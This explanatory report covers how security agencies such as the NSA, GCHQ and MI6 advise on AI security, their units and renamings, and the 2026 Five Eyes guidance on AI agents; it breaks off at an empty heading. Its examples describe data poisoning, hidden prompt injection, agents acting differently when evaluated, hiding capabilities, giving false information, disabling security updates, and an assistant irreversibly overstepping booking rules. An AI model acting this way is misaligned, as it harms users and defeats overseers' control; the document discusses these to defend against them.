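# How intelligence and security agencies advise governments on AI, and the units they set up to do it

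## What security agencies advise on, and through which units

Intelligence and security agencies find out what hostile states, terrorists and criminals are doing, and they protect their government's secrets. Recently they have also begun advising other parts of government, and often companies and the public, on which artificial intelligence (AI) systems to use, how to protect them and when not to use them. Some agencies do this through an advisory unit, a standing team that advises other officials on adopting, testing or securing AI. Others spread the work across existing departments.

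The agencies differ mainly in how they get their information. A signals-intelligence agency, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States or GCHQ in Britain, intercepts and interprets communications and other electronic signals. A foreign-intelligence service, such as the CIA, Britain's MI6 or the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS), collects secrets abroad, largely from people willing to pass them on. ASIS's work can cover economic matters as well as national security, according to its *Candidate Information Pack* for AI and data-science recruits. A cyber-security agency defends computer networks and tells others how to defend theirs. Defence ministries run the armed forces, and they buy and operate a lot of software.

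A single agency often does more than one of these jobs. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's lead authority on cyber security, is part of GCHQ, which also listens in on foreign networks.

### User, defender and adviser

A signals agency might use a model to sort intercepted messages because the agency collects far more than its analysts can read, in languages that few of them speak. The model would translate each message, score its likely importance and pass the top few hundred to a person.

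That makes the agency a user of AI. It also has to defend the model, because a hostile service would gain a lot by stopping the model from detecting things or by learning what it is built to detect. Once the agency has worked out how to run and protect the model, it becomes an adviser, because other ministries with similar plans will want to know what it learned.

GCHQ publicly discusses the first role in a chapter on AI inside the agency in *Pioneering a New National Security*, its paper on the ethics of AI. All three roles appear in *NCSC Senior AI Technologist Lead*, a GCHQ recruitment notice that closed on 2 September 2026. Recruits might build prototypes, evaluate AI-enabled systems, detect adversaries or support secure deployment. As their expertise grows, they are to give technical advice across the public and private sectors.

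The University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) distinguishes "security of AI" from "AI for security". "Security of AI" deals with the risks of adopting AI, and includes guarding the message sorter. "AI for security" means using AI to reduce cyber risks, for example with a model that watches a network for intruders. The NCSC is hiring for both under one job title, so an outsider may not be able to tell from a title containing "AI" and "security" which kind of work the job involves.

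The NSA justifies its advisory role by arguing that attackers make good defenders. In *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the web page of its AI Security Center under that unit's new official name, the agency claims to bring "a hacker mindset to defense" and cites its knowledge of what adversaries are trying. This is the agency's own account, but the reasoning is sound up to a point, because people who break into systems know how systems fail. However, an agency that finds a flaw in a widely used model may prefer to exploit it abroad, and every warning it gives at home makes that harder.

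### Security, safety and assurance

AI security means protecting an AI system, its data and its model from theft, tampering and misuse. The classic worry is a poisoned training set. The message sorter was trained on old messages that analysts had labelled by importance. An adversary with access to them could add a few hundred messages that contain a harmless-looking phrase and are labelled unimportant. The model would work normally on everything else, so it could pass an ordinary accuracy test. Months later, the adversary could put the phrase in messages it wants to hide, and the model would rank them as unimportant.

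Conventional cyber security might not catch this, because protecting a server does not remove a fault that came in with the training data. The NSA therefore treats AI security as secure software development extended to the whole life of a system, including the training data, the training software and the model itself. MI6's *AI Security Architect*, a 2026 recruitment notice, lists similar risks: model integrity, provenance, poisoning and misuse. For the sorter, checking provenance, or where a model and its data came from, is probably the most useful of the four, since the trouble began with messages nobody could account for.

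AI safety means preventing harm from what an AI system itself does or enables, including when nobody has attacked it. Suppose the sorter processes a remark in a dialect that was rare in its training data. It mistranslates a comment about moving a cousin's furniture as one about moving weapons, without flagging any uncertainty, and an analyst passes the translation to their superiors. This is a safety failure because officials may act on a false report, even though every security control worked and no adversary was involved. Safety also covers harm that a model helps its users cause, such as by enabling someone with no training to make a chemical weapon.

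Agency documents are likely to blur this boundary. The NSA, for example, defines AI security as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Taken literally, "doing the wrong thing" would include the mistranslation. But the agency's next sentence is about attacks, thefts and damage, which suggests the narrower meaning.

Adoption means putting a system into regular use, not just buying it or trying it out. The agency has adopted the sorter once analysts rely on its ranking to decide what to read. From then on, both kinds of failure have consequences, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the sorter is good enough.

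The evidence for that decision is assurance: evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system does what it should and that people can correct it when it does not. MI6's *AI Assurance Advisor*, another 2026 recruitment notice, gives an unusually concrete picture of the work. The adviser assesses the risks of an AI system, weighs proposed fixes against what the project is for, identifies the risk that remains, and gives "clear, honest advice on whether a system is safe and ready for deployment". For the sorter, the file might hold

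- accuracy scores for each language, measured on messages that linguists have already translated
- a record of where the training messages came from
- a weekly sample of low-ranked messages that a human reads anyway
- a tested way of going back to the previous version.

The weekly sample is perhaps the best item on the list. It takes a few hours of an analyst's time and might reveal the poisoning, which would not show up in the accuracy scores.

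MI6 wants its adviser to be independent but also embedded in live AI projects, working daily with the teams whose systems are under review. There are good reasons for both. An outsider learns too little about a project, and too late, but someone who has spent six months helping it will find it harder to say that it isn't ready.

### Advice and binding rules

Most of what security agencies and their civilian counterparts publish on AI is advice, at least for companies, which can decide whether to follow it. A regulation would oblige them to comply and give an authority some means of enforcing it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, helps industry write voluntary standards, and its AI testing centre works with developers through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence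 (CAISSI)*.

Among other things, the White House's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks companies to let the government examine new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, for up to 30 days before wider release. Sharing is voluntary, but Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* treated this as a sharp turn away from a hands-off policy.

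Different security rules apply to national security systems, which are government computer systems used for intelligence, military command or similar work, and these rules can bind whoever owns the system. The network the message sorter runs on would be one such system. In the United States, an interagency body called the Committee on National Security Systems sets security policy for them. The June order, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), gave the committee 30 days to make these systems' cyber defence a priority.

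A recommendation that is voluntary for a company can be mandatory for a government agency. For example, a security agency's guidance may include "keep a record of where your training data came from". A company that sells translation software can ignore this, but a government agency that runs a national security system has to comply if the rules for such systems include it.

Voluntary guidance can also become binding through contracts. When a ministry copies guidance into a contract, the supplier who signs it must follow that guidance, even though no regulator requires it. Guidance can spread widely this way, especially when the buyer is a defence ministry.

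Advice inside an agency also has more influence than the word "advice" suggests. MI6's adviser writes for project teams, governance boards and senior leaders, and works with accreditors, the officials who formally approve systems for use. A board can overrule a written finding that the sorter is not ready, but it would then be responsible for the result.

### Four kinds of unit

The units that do this work have confusing names and overlapping duties. Sorting them by main task helps.

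Some units work on securing AI, and the clearest example is the NSA's AI Security Center, which covers US national security systems and the companies that supply the military. If its staff were asked about the message sorter, they would want to know whether an adversary could tamper with the model or steal it.

Others write guidance so that organisations don't each have to work out the answers for themselves. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, write some of it jointly. Agencies also do this work privately and on a smaller scale. The Office of National Intelligence's *EOI EL1 Assistant Director, Data Strategy (Multiple Roles)* (2025) advertises posts in an Australian team that works across the country's intelligence community to coordinate advice on government policy, especially on the safe and responsible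 use of AI.

Some units promote AI adoption because they worry that analysts and soldiers are still waiting for tools that already exist. The Pentagon's AI office is responsible for getting such tools to troops "at speed and scale", according to a department announcement carried in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

Testing advanced models is mostly the job of civilian AI institutes. These government bodies are separate from the security agencies and also publish research or standards. The US has CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards centre, and Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). They would be less interested in the sorter than in the general-purpose model it is built on, and in what else that model could do if someone misused it.

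Almost every unit has more than one task. The NSA's centre also develops and promotes good practice. CAISI helps to write guidelines, and coordinates its evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The main task still matters, because it determines what a unit's superiors will count as failure. They would see six weeks of extra checks on the sorter as diligence in a testing unit, but as a missed deadline in an adoption office.

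People often call such a unit an AI "hub" or an "advisory hub". On the public evidence, the term describes a type of unit, and no security agency seems to use it as a formal name. GCHQ, MI6 and Australia's Office of National Intelligence have all advertised for people to give or coordinate advice on AI, and none of their notices mentions a hub. The nearest official use is civilian, in a recruitment notice that describes Australia's AI Safety Institute as "the government's hub of AI safety expertise". Journalists use the word more freely. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, applies it to the Pentagon's whole AI office, while ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* uses it for GenAI.mil, a software service. Security agencies publish little about their internal structure, so a unit with that title could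 exist without the public knowing.

### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

The American units now appear under new names. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change earlier regulations, contracts or grants, according to the full text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.

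The order's stated reason is that current systems have outgrown the old term. The newspaper's explanation is that the technology has become unpopular and the White House wants to improve its image.

The order gives "super intelligence" the same definition that federal law already gives "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. The message sorter meets this definition, and so would a much simpler program. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system well beyond human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out, so readers may misunderstand a US document that announces the deployment of "super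 intelligence" when the system is, for example, a translation tool.

Three of the units that matter here have changed their names.

| Parent body | Older name | Official name since autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center |
| Commerce Department (NIST) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
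| Department of Defense | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Super Intelligence Office (SIO) |

The Commerce Department's centre had its new name by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used it. The Pentagon followed on 13 November. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up in October under the Director of National Intelligence, had no earlier name.

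Other departments have applied the order in much the same way. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extends the term to emails, speeches and job titles but leaves legal language and historical records unchanged. According to The Vanguard USA, the Marine Corps told its personnel on 23 October to switch to the term and added that the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use stay the same.

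That could change if Congress acts. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", which might be wider than the present definition of AI. Contracts, grant programmes and agency guidance use the present definition, so a new one could change what suppliers have to do. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal, but the adviser may still have met the deadline, because the order only required him to submit one to the president.

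## The NSA's AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, who then ran the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. A recent NSA study had found that the agency needed to focus more on securing AI. As Defense One reported in *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023), Nakasone gave two reasons: the military and its suppliers were putting more AI into their systems, and he expected adversaries to start looking for weaknesses in it.

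The second reason was a forecast in 2023, but the NSA presents it as a fact on the centre's web page, writing that "our adversaries are using and testing tools" against AI systems. The agency gives no example there, perhaps because one would reveal how it found out.

Nakasone said the centre would bring together all of the NSA's work on AI security. The Defense Department's own report, Clark's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (2023), does not list the teams or projects involved, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the centre was new and how much was existing work under a new name. Nakasone was the outgoing director, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), so his successors would do most of the work of building the centre.

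He put the new unit inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center because AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility", Breaking Defense reported. There the NSA works with companies, other agencies and foreign partners, helps military suppliers protect their networks, and uses what it knows about state hackers to advise defenders. The choice made sense because private companies develop much of the AI that the armed forces want. A cybersecurity office is less obviously suited to catching AI failures that involve no attacker, such as a translation model misreading a rare dialect.

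Clark said the centre would "oversee" the development and integration of AI in national security systems. Nakasone made the weaker claim that it would contribute to best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, with the aim of promoting secure adoption. Unlike an overseer, a body that only contributes to guidelines cannot stop a project. Nakasone's description fits better with what the centre has since published.

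Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative advocacy group, objected to the announcement, arguing that an agency with a record of abusing its data collection should not get more power. TheBlaze's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration* relayed his comments from Fox News. An NSA spokesperson replied that the agency's rules on privacy and civil liberties would be the foundation of the centre's work. Schweppe was mostly objecting to the NSA using AI to spy, which Nakasone had not announced. But some companies may hesitate to show the NSA how their AI systems work, because the agency also breaks into systems.

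Congress later established the centre in law through the annual defence act for fiscal year 2025. The act requires the centre to write guidance against "counter-AI" techniques, ways of attacking or fooling AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The centre must also promote secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems and military suppliers.

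### What the centre protects, and from what

Those managers and suppliers are the centre's clients because the NSA director is also the National Manager for National Security Systems, the official responsible for protecting such systems across the government. Hospitals aren't clients, though they can read the centre's guidance and may find it useful.

The NSA sets three tenets for the centre: detect and counter vulnerabilities in AI, build partnerships with industry and other experts, and develop and promote good security practice. None of them involves approving or refusing a system.

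The agency's definition of AI security covers three failures: a system can learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. Each needs a different defence. Suppose a company that maintains fighter jets builds an AI assistant for its mechanics. The assistant has learned from twenty years of repair records and can search manuals and order parts.

Data poisoning, the same method that could hide messages from the sorter, can also teach the assistant the wrong thing. An intruder edits a few hundred repair records before training so that a certain kind of crack in a turbine blade appears harmless, and the assistant later tells mechanics to leave cracked blades in service. The company needs to know who changed which records, and when.

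An attacker can also make an AI system **do the wrong thing** during use, even if its training data is sound. For example, a supplier's manual might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to order 400 fuel pumps. A mechanic sees an ordinary page, but the assistant follows the instruction and places the order. Security specialists call this prompt injection. There is no reliable way to make a model ignore such text, so a cautious company would also limit what the assistant can do alone, for example by having a person approve every large order.

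The assistant has access to records of which squadrons are waiting for which parts, so a spy with a clerk's password could ask it fifty routine questions about part numbers and work out how many jets can fly. This is hard to catch with a filter that checks one answer at a time, because no single answer is secret. Restricting the records that the assistant can open for each user would be safer.

Nakasone also wanted to stop foreign actors from stealing American AI. A spy with a stolen copy of the mechanics' assistant could ask it as many questions as they liked without anyone noticing. His successor, General Timothy Haugh, said in September 2024 that the centre could add value by protecting intellectual property and by defending models "to ensure that they're being used properly", according to a Defense Department report carried by the 315th Airlift Wing. Haugh was talking about security,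 though "used properly" could cover much more than theft and tampering.

### From intelligence to written advice

The NSA's statements suggest that the agency first learns what attackers are after, then exchanges information with companies, looks for weaknesses in AI systems and finally writes advice. The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

It begins with intelligence, such as an intercepted message that might show a foreign service is interested in the jet company's repair records. The NSA would remove anything that reveals how it knows and pass on a warning. If this works, it is the centre's main advantage over a commercial security firm, which sees attacks on its own customers but can't listen to the people planning them. Nakasone named "leveraging foreign intelligence insights" as part of the centre's job, and when asked about deepfakes and the 2024 election,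 he said the centre would help his staff understand adversaries' techniques. These are officials' claims about what the centre would do. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means readers of the centre's guidance can't tell whether any of it came from intelligence.

The exchange with companies at least has a documented channel, because the Collaboration Center already existed for that purpose. Nakasone said the centre would also work with national laboratories, universities, other intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and "select foreign partners".

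A case from December 2026 gives an idea of what such an exchange can produce. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cyber offices announced this without giving details, and said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged owners of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, which uses mathematical problems that even a quantum computer should find hard. Its instructions were quite specific:

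- find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved
- use longer keys as a stopgap on systems that cannot move to the new standards yet
- isolate and monitor any system that nobody can fix immediately, a step reported in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

The centre is supposed to work roughly this way, with a private disclosure leading to public instructions. But Matishak and Martin do not mention the centre, and the NSA had encryption specialists long before it had an AI unit. The link between the disclosure and the advice is also weaker than it appears. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken the methods it wanted removed. A few days earlier, the AI company Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards, and the NSA left those standards unchanged. It was unclear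 whether Anthropic's work was among the discoveries the agencies had in mind.

Evaluation, the third step, is harder to see from outside. Nakasone promised an "evaluation methodology", which is a way of testing systems rather than test results. Some members of Congress wanted more. A now-defunct 2024 version of the bill to establish the centre included a research test bed and access to companies' proprietary models for qualified researchers, according to AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024). A test bed would have let outside researchers attack a copy of something like the mechanics' assistant and report what they found. The NSA also helps test frontier models, alongside the Commerce Department, but those tests cover what the models can do as well as how secure they are.

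Written guidance is the best documented step because it is public. The NSA announced four pieces of guidance on securing AI between the centre's launch and the end of 2025, according to its list of press releases tagged "AI". This count leaves out releases on phishing, a conference and standards bodies.

| Date | Guidance | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | Building, deploying and running AI securely |
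| April 2024 | Deploying AI Systems Securely | Running AI systems that another organisation built |
| May 2025 | AI Data Security | Protecting the data used to train and operate AI |
| December 2025 | Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology | AI in the computers that control machinery, such as pumps and power plants |

The tag may miss some documents. The NSA signs much of its guidance jointly with the other Five Eyes cyber agencies, and in its short descriptions of these documents it credits the centre by name for only one, the May 2025 guidance. The first document came out two months after Nakasone's speech, so the centre probably contributed little to it.

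The guidance matches the agency's definition fairly well. The jet company would use the 2025 document on data to protect its repair records, and the 2024 one if it had bought its assistant from someone else. The 2024 document is explicitly for the centre's two groups of clients, who often buy AI instead of making it. But you can't tell from a list of publications whether the jet company changed anything after reading them.

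An outside reviewer would need some basic figures, but the NSA gives neither a staff number nor a budget on the centre's page. The agency as a whole probably employs more than 30,000 people, but the centre could have twenty or several hundred. With twenty, it could write guidance and answer a few urgent calls, but it could not examine individual systems for thousands of suppliers.

Tahira Mammen was the centre's chief in September 2024, when she appeared on the NSA's podcast with Vinh Nguyen, the agency's Chief Responsible AI Officer. The two posts suggest that the NSA separated securing AI from governing its own use of it.

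### New tasks in 2025 and 2026

Congress gave the NSA director a further task in the defence law for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025. The director must write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), and must also identify vulnerabilities, work with outside organisations and keep the guidance up to date. This is close to the centre's existing remit, so its staff would naturally do the work. The law lets the director publish the guidance at a classified or an unclassified level. If it were classified, the public and companies without security clearances would not see it.

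Two presidential memoranda followed in June 2026. The first, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals with AI across defence and intelligence. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), President Trump signed it on 5 June, and it gave the NSA and other bodies tasks with deadlines. The article interprets the memorandum as a shift from governing AI cautiously to adopting it quickly. That puts a security unit in an awkward position, because following its advice often takes time.

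The second, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), followed a week later and covers the cyber security of national security systems in general. MeriTalk reported that it strengthens the NSA director's role as National Manager. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, the director approves security standards, evaluates and certifies security technologies, develops measures of how well agencies defend these systems, and regularly assesses them. He also helps the White House budget office check that civilian agencies follow the rules for any national security systems they run.

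These duties belong to the director, and only some of them concern AI. They could still give the centre's advice more weight, because although the centre would only advise, the director can turn a recommendation, such as keeping a log of every change to training data, into a binding standard for national security systems.

It is hard to tell how much of this the NSA has delivered. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a statement that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk and that organisations had to act quickly. It came ten days after the second memorandum, but five countries probably need longer than that to agree on a joint statement. The December encryption guidance is more likely to have resulted from the memorandum, which makes the director the government's authority on encryption for these systems. But the NSA had been pressing for quantum-resistant encryption for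 years and might have issued similar advice anyway.

### The 2026 reorganisation

In early September 2026, the NSA's new director, General Joshua Rudd, told staff he would reorganize the whole agency. He planned five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The Washington Post first reported the plan on 13 September. Its report and those that followed relied on current and former officials who spoke anonymously, and the NSA did not respond to requests for comment.

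Matishak's *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (2026) reports that the mission centres will replace existing directorates. But Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), which carries the Post's report in Spanish, leaves open whether they will replace existing divisions or sit on top of them. Matishak's sources also said that Rudd had already picked the head of the AI centre, while the Post's sources did not know whether he had filled any of the positions. Each centre's head would have roughly the powers of a deputy director of the NSA.

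A mission centre for AI is different from the AI Security Center, despite the similar names. The reports do not explain what the new body would do. It might run the NSA's own AI tools, study foreign AI, protect American AI or do all three. The AI Security Center's place is also unclear from the reports, because Matishak found it unclear what would happen to its host, the Collaboration Center.

The AI Security Center could plausibly go to either of two mission centres, one for cybersecurity and one for AI. In the cybersecurity centre, it would stay close to the people who deal with companies, in line with Nakasone's original reasoning. In the AI centre, it would work beside colleagues who build and use AI and would learn about new systems earlier. But its chief might then answer to someone whose main goal is to get those systems running, which would make it easier to bury a warning that the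 mechanics' assistant needs another month of checks. Congress has established the AI Security Center in law, so Rudd presumably can't just abolish it, but he may have a lot of freedom over its staffing and rank.

The new mission directors had until the end of September to submit their plans, and the rollout was to begin in mid-October, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*, which relays the Post's reporting. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also gave October as the expected start. Officials hoped everything would be fully working by January 2027. Rudd had told senators at his confirmation hearing that his "first priority is speed". One former official said that Rudd admitted not knowing how to carry out the plan and would "rush into reversible decisions".

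Making decisions quickly is a reasonable way to reorganise if the decisions can be reversed. That is mostly true of changes to an organisation chart but not of losing experienced people, and another former official said the agency was already "begging" leaders who had left to come back.

The NSA's history gives some grounds for doubt. About a decade ago, a reorganisation called NSA21 tried to merge the staff who break into foreign systems with the staff who defend American ones. Matishak reports that current and former officials regard it as a failure that added to the bureaucratic confusion. NSA21 was scheduled to take two years, but a former official told the Post that the broader effort is still unfinished. The agency started another plan, EVO25, around the beginning of Trump's second term and then abandoned it.

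Nakasone supports the new plan. On 6 October 2026 he called it "probably necessary", given faster cyberattacks, AI and competition with China, as Otto reported in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (2026). As an example of the pressure, he said that intruders took hours to move from the first computer they broke into to the rest of a network when he became director in 2018, but an average of 29 minutes in 2025. He warned that the result would depend on "how you implement the change".

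He founded the AI Security Center and now sits on the board of OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the government tests, so he is not a neutral observer. His warning about execution is more credible than his endorsement, since a former director has little to gain from casting doubt on his old agency's plans. He also said that half of the government's national security workforce, which would have to carry out those plans, is over 50, only a tenth is under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately.

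Little seems to have become public about the reorganisation since then. On 19 November the NSA's website still listed the AI Security Center as part of the Collaboration Center. This suggests that the Collaboration Center still existed after the first month of the rollout, although agencies are often slow to update their web pages.

A network failure that began on 17 November kept much of the NSA's workforce at home for at least three days, according to CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* (2026). Officials said it was not a cyberattack and seemed to come from how the agency handled security updates for PHP, a programming language that most of the world's websites use. The most sensitive intelligence systems kept working. There is no obvious reason to blame the reorganisation, since a former senior NSA official told CNN that the same internal network had gone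 down during upgrades several times before. But the agency lost working days with less than two months left before the January target.

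## Joint guidance on AI agents from the Five Eyes cyber agencies

On 30 April 2026 the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions with little step-by-step human direction. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can send a bad email as well as write one.

Six agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals-intelligence agency, led the work through its Australian Cyber Security Centre. The others are the NSA, the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA, which helps to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, is the only one of the six from outside signals intelligence.

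The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, industry and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, but companies do not have to follow it. In its press release, the NSA (2026) also recommended the guidance to the defence sector.

The guidance covers agents built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The model is connected to tools, outside data, a memory and software that plans the work. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as keeping a server running, and the model works out the steps and calls the tools to carry them out. Some agents can also create other agents to do parts of the job. Because the agent reads emails and web pages as it works, it is vulnerable to prompt injection.

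### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and give a short scenario for each. They sort the controls by whether someone is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent, so readers have to work out which controls suit which risk.

The agencies put privilege first, because an agent can do as much damage as its permissions allow. In their example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. The agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task needs, its own identity with its own cryptographic keys, and credentials that expire when the job ends.

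Poor design and configuration cause similar problems. A customer-support agent might check at start-up whether it may look up accounts, and then rely on that answer all day. If an attacker takes over its scheduling add-on, the old permission still works. Without barriers between systems, the attacker can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The remedy is to check permission at every request, put barriers between agents and use only add-ons from an approved list.

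The behaviour risks differ most from ordinary cyber security risks because some of them need no attacker. An agent with the goal of keeping a system running might switch off security updates because they require a restart. A similar case occurred in August 2026, when an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The day after ABC News reported the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited it as an example of what the guidance had warned about.

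The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, and that some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they can do. These are mostly AI safety problems, although the agencies classify them as security risks. Their recommended controls include a list of forbidden actions, tests that look for loopholes, and human approval before any action with serious consequences.

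Structural risks arise when several agents work together, because a small error can spread. For example, one agent might make up a result, the next might treat it as true, and another might then pick a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. Models choose tools partly by their descriptions, and they pick persuasively worded ones more often. The agencies therefore recommend plain, standard tool descriptions, limits on each agent's computing use, and checks on what agents pass to each other.

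The last group concerns accountability. If three agents handle a payment and the wrong amount goes out, it may be hard to tell which one made the mistake, or which person should answer for it. The agencies recommend one log for all exchanges between agents, references that show where the key parts of an answer came from, and a policy that settles who is legally responsible. They concede that such logs can grow very long and repetitive, which makes them hard to use.

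The guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices for the four stages, with little indication of which matter most. A large security team can work with that, but a firm with one IT manager would probably do better to start with permissions, because tight permissions limit the damage from almost every other failure.

The agencies write that reliable validation of AI agents is "nearly impossible" because small changes in a test can change the result, and existing tests cover only part of what happens in real use. An organisation could therefore follow every recommendation and still lack much of the assurance it would want before relying on an agent.

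### When not to use an agent

Given that admission, the most important advice may be the introduction's statement that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies also advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, they suggest also considering other solutions, including dropping tasks that have little value. Until standards and tests improve, they prioritise being able to reverse actions over gains in efficiency.

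This limit to low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with the rest of the agencies' advice. They note that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and infrastructure. For high-stakes actions, they recommend agreement among several agents plus a person's approval, which an organisation would not need if it used agents only for low-risk tasks. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations that use agents for cyber defence, which is not a low-risk task. Its conditions include human approval for high-impact actions and more autonomy only as confidence grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

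The agencies most likely included the controls because they expect organisations to go beyond the limit and want to make that less dangerous. That is reasonable, but a manager keen to use an agent for something risky could read the controls as permission.

### A contractor's email agent

Suppose a company that maintains fighter jets wants an agent to read incoming email and open maintenance tickets, which two clerks now do by hand. Squadrons write in about faulty aircraft, and the company's own staff write in about broken hangar doors and lights.

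The limit on sensitive tasks rules out using an agent for emails about aircraft faults, because they reveal which jets can't fly. The clerks should go on handling those. Building repairs look more suitable, since a mistaken ticket about a light does little harm and anyone can cancel it. Even then, the company should ask whether it needs an agent, because a web form with boxes for the building and the fault would produce the same ticket without a model that an attacker could trick.

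If staff won't use the form, the company could go ahead with a separate mailbox for building repairs. The guidance does not cover this case in detail, but applying it gives roughly the following:

| Action | What the agent may do | What the company logs | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Read the repairs mailbox and no other | Each message read, with the time | None |
| Open a ticket | Create tickets, up to an hourly limit | The ticket and the email behind it | A clerk approves every ticket at first, and later checks a sample |
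| Close or delete a ticket | Nothing | Any attempt | A clerk does this |
| Call in an outside repair firm | Draft the request | The draft and the approver's name | Always, before anything goes out |
| Use a new tool or mailbox | Nothing | Every change in permissions | The system's owner decides |
| Change or delete logs | Nothing | Any attempt, on a system that the agent can't write to | A person reviews every request |

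The company decides which actions need approval. The agencies are firm that nobody should leave this decision to the agent.

Suppose an attacker sends an email about a broken heater, with a hidden instruction to forward the last hundred messages to an outside address. The model may well follow the instruction, but the agent has no permission to send email, so the attempt fails and the log records it. The attacker could still make the agent open false tickets until it reached the hourly limit. A filter might catch some of these emails before the model reads them, but the agencies expect filtering to solve only part of the problem.

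A harder case involves no attacker. Suppose a mechanic writes to the mailbox for non-sensitive repairs that the door of hangar 3 is stuck with two jets behind it. That detail makes the message sensitive, but the agent copies it into a request, which a clerk in a hurry to get the door fixed sends to an outside firm. Tight permissions wouldn't prevent this. The company would need a check on outgoing text and a rule that the agent stops and hands over to a clerk whenever a message mentions aircraft.

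Before launch, the company should attack the agent with emails like these in a closed test environment and rehearse shutting it down. It should give the agent few permissions at first and add more only if the results justify it. This work takes time, so for a few dozen tickets a week, the two clerks may well be cheaper than the agent.

### How the advice changed from 2024 to 2026

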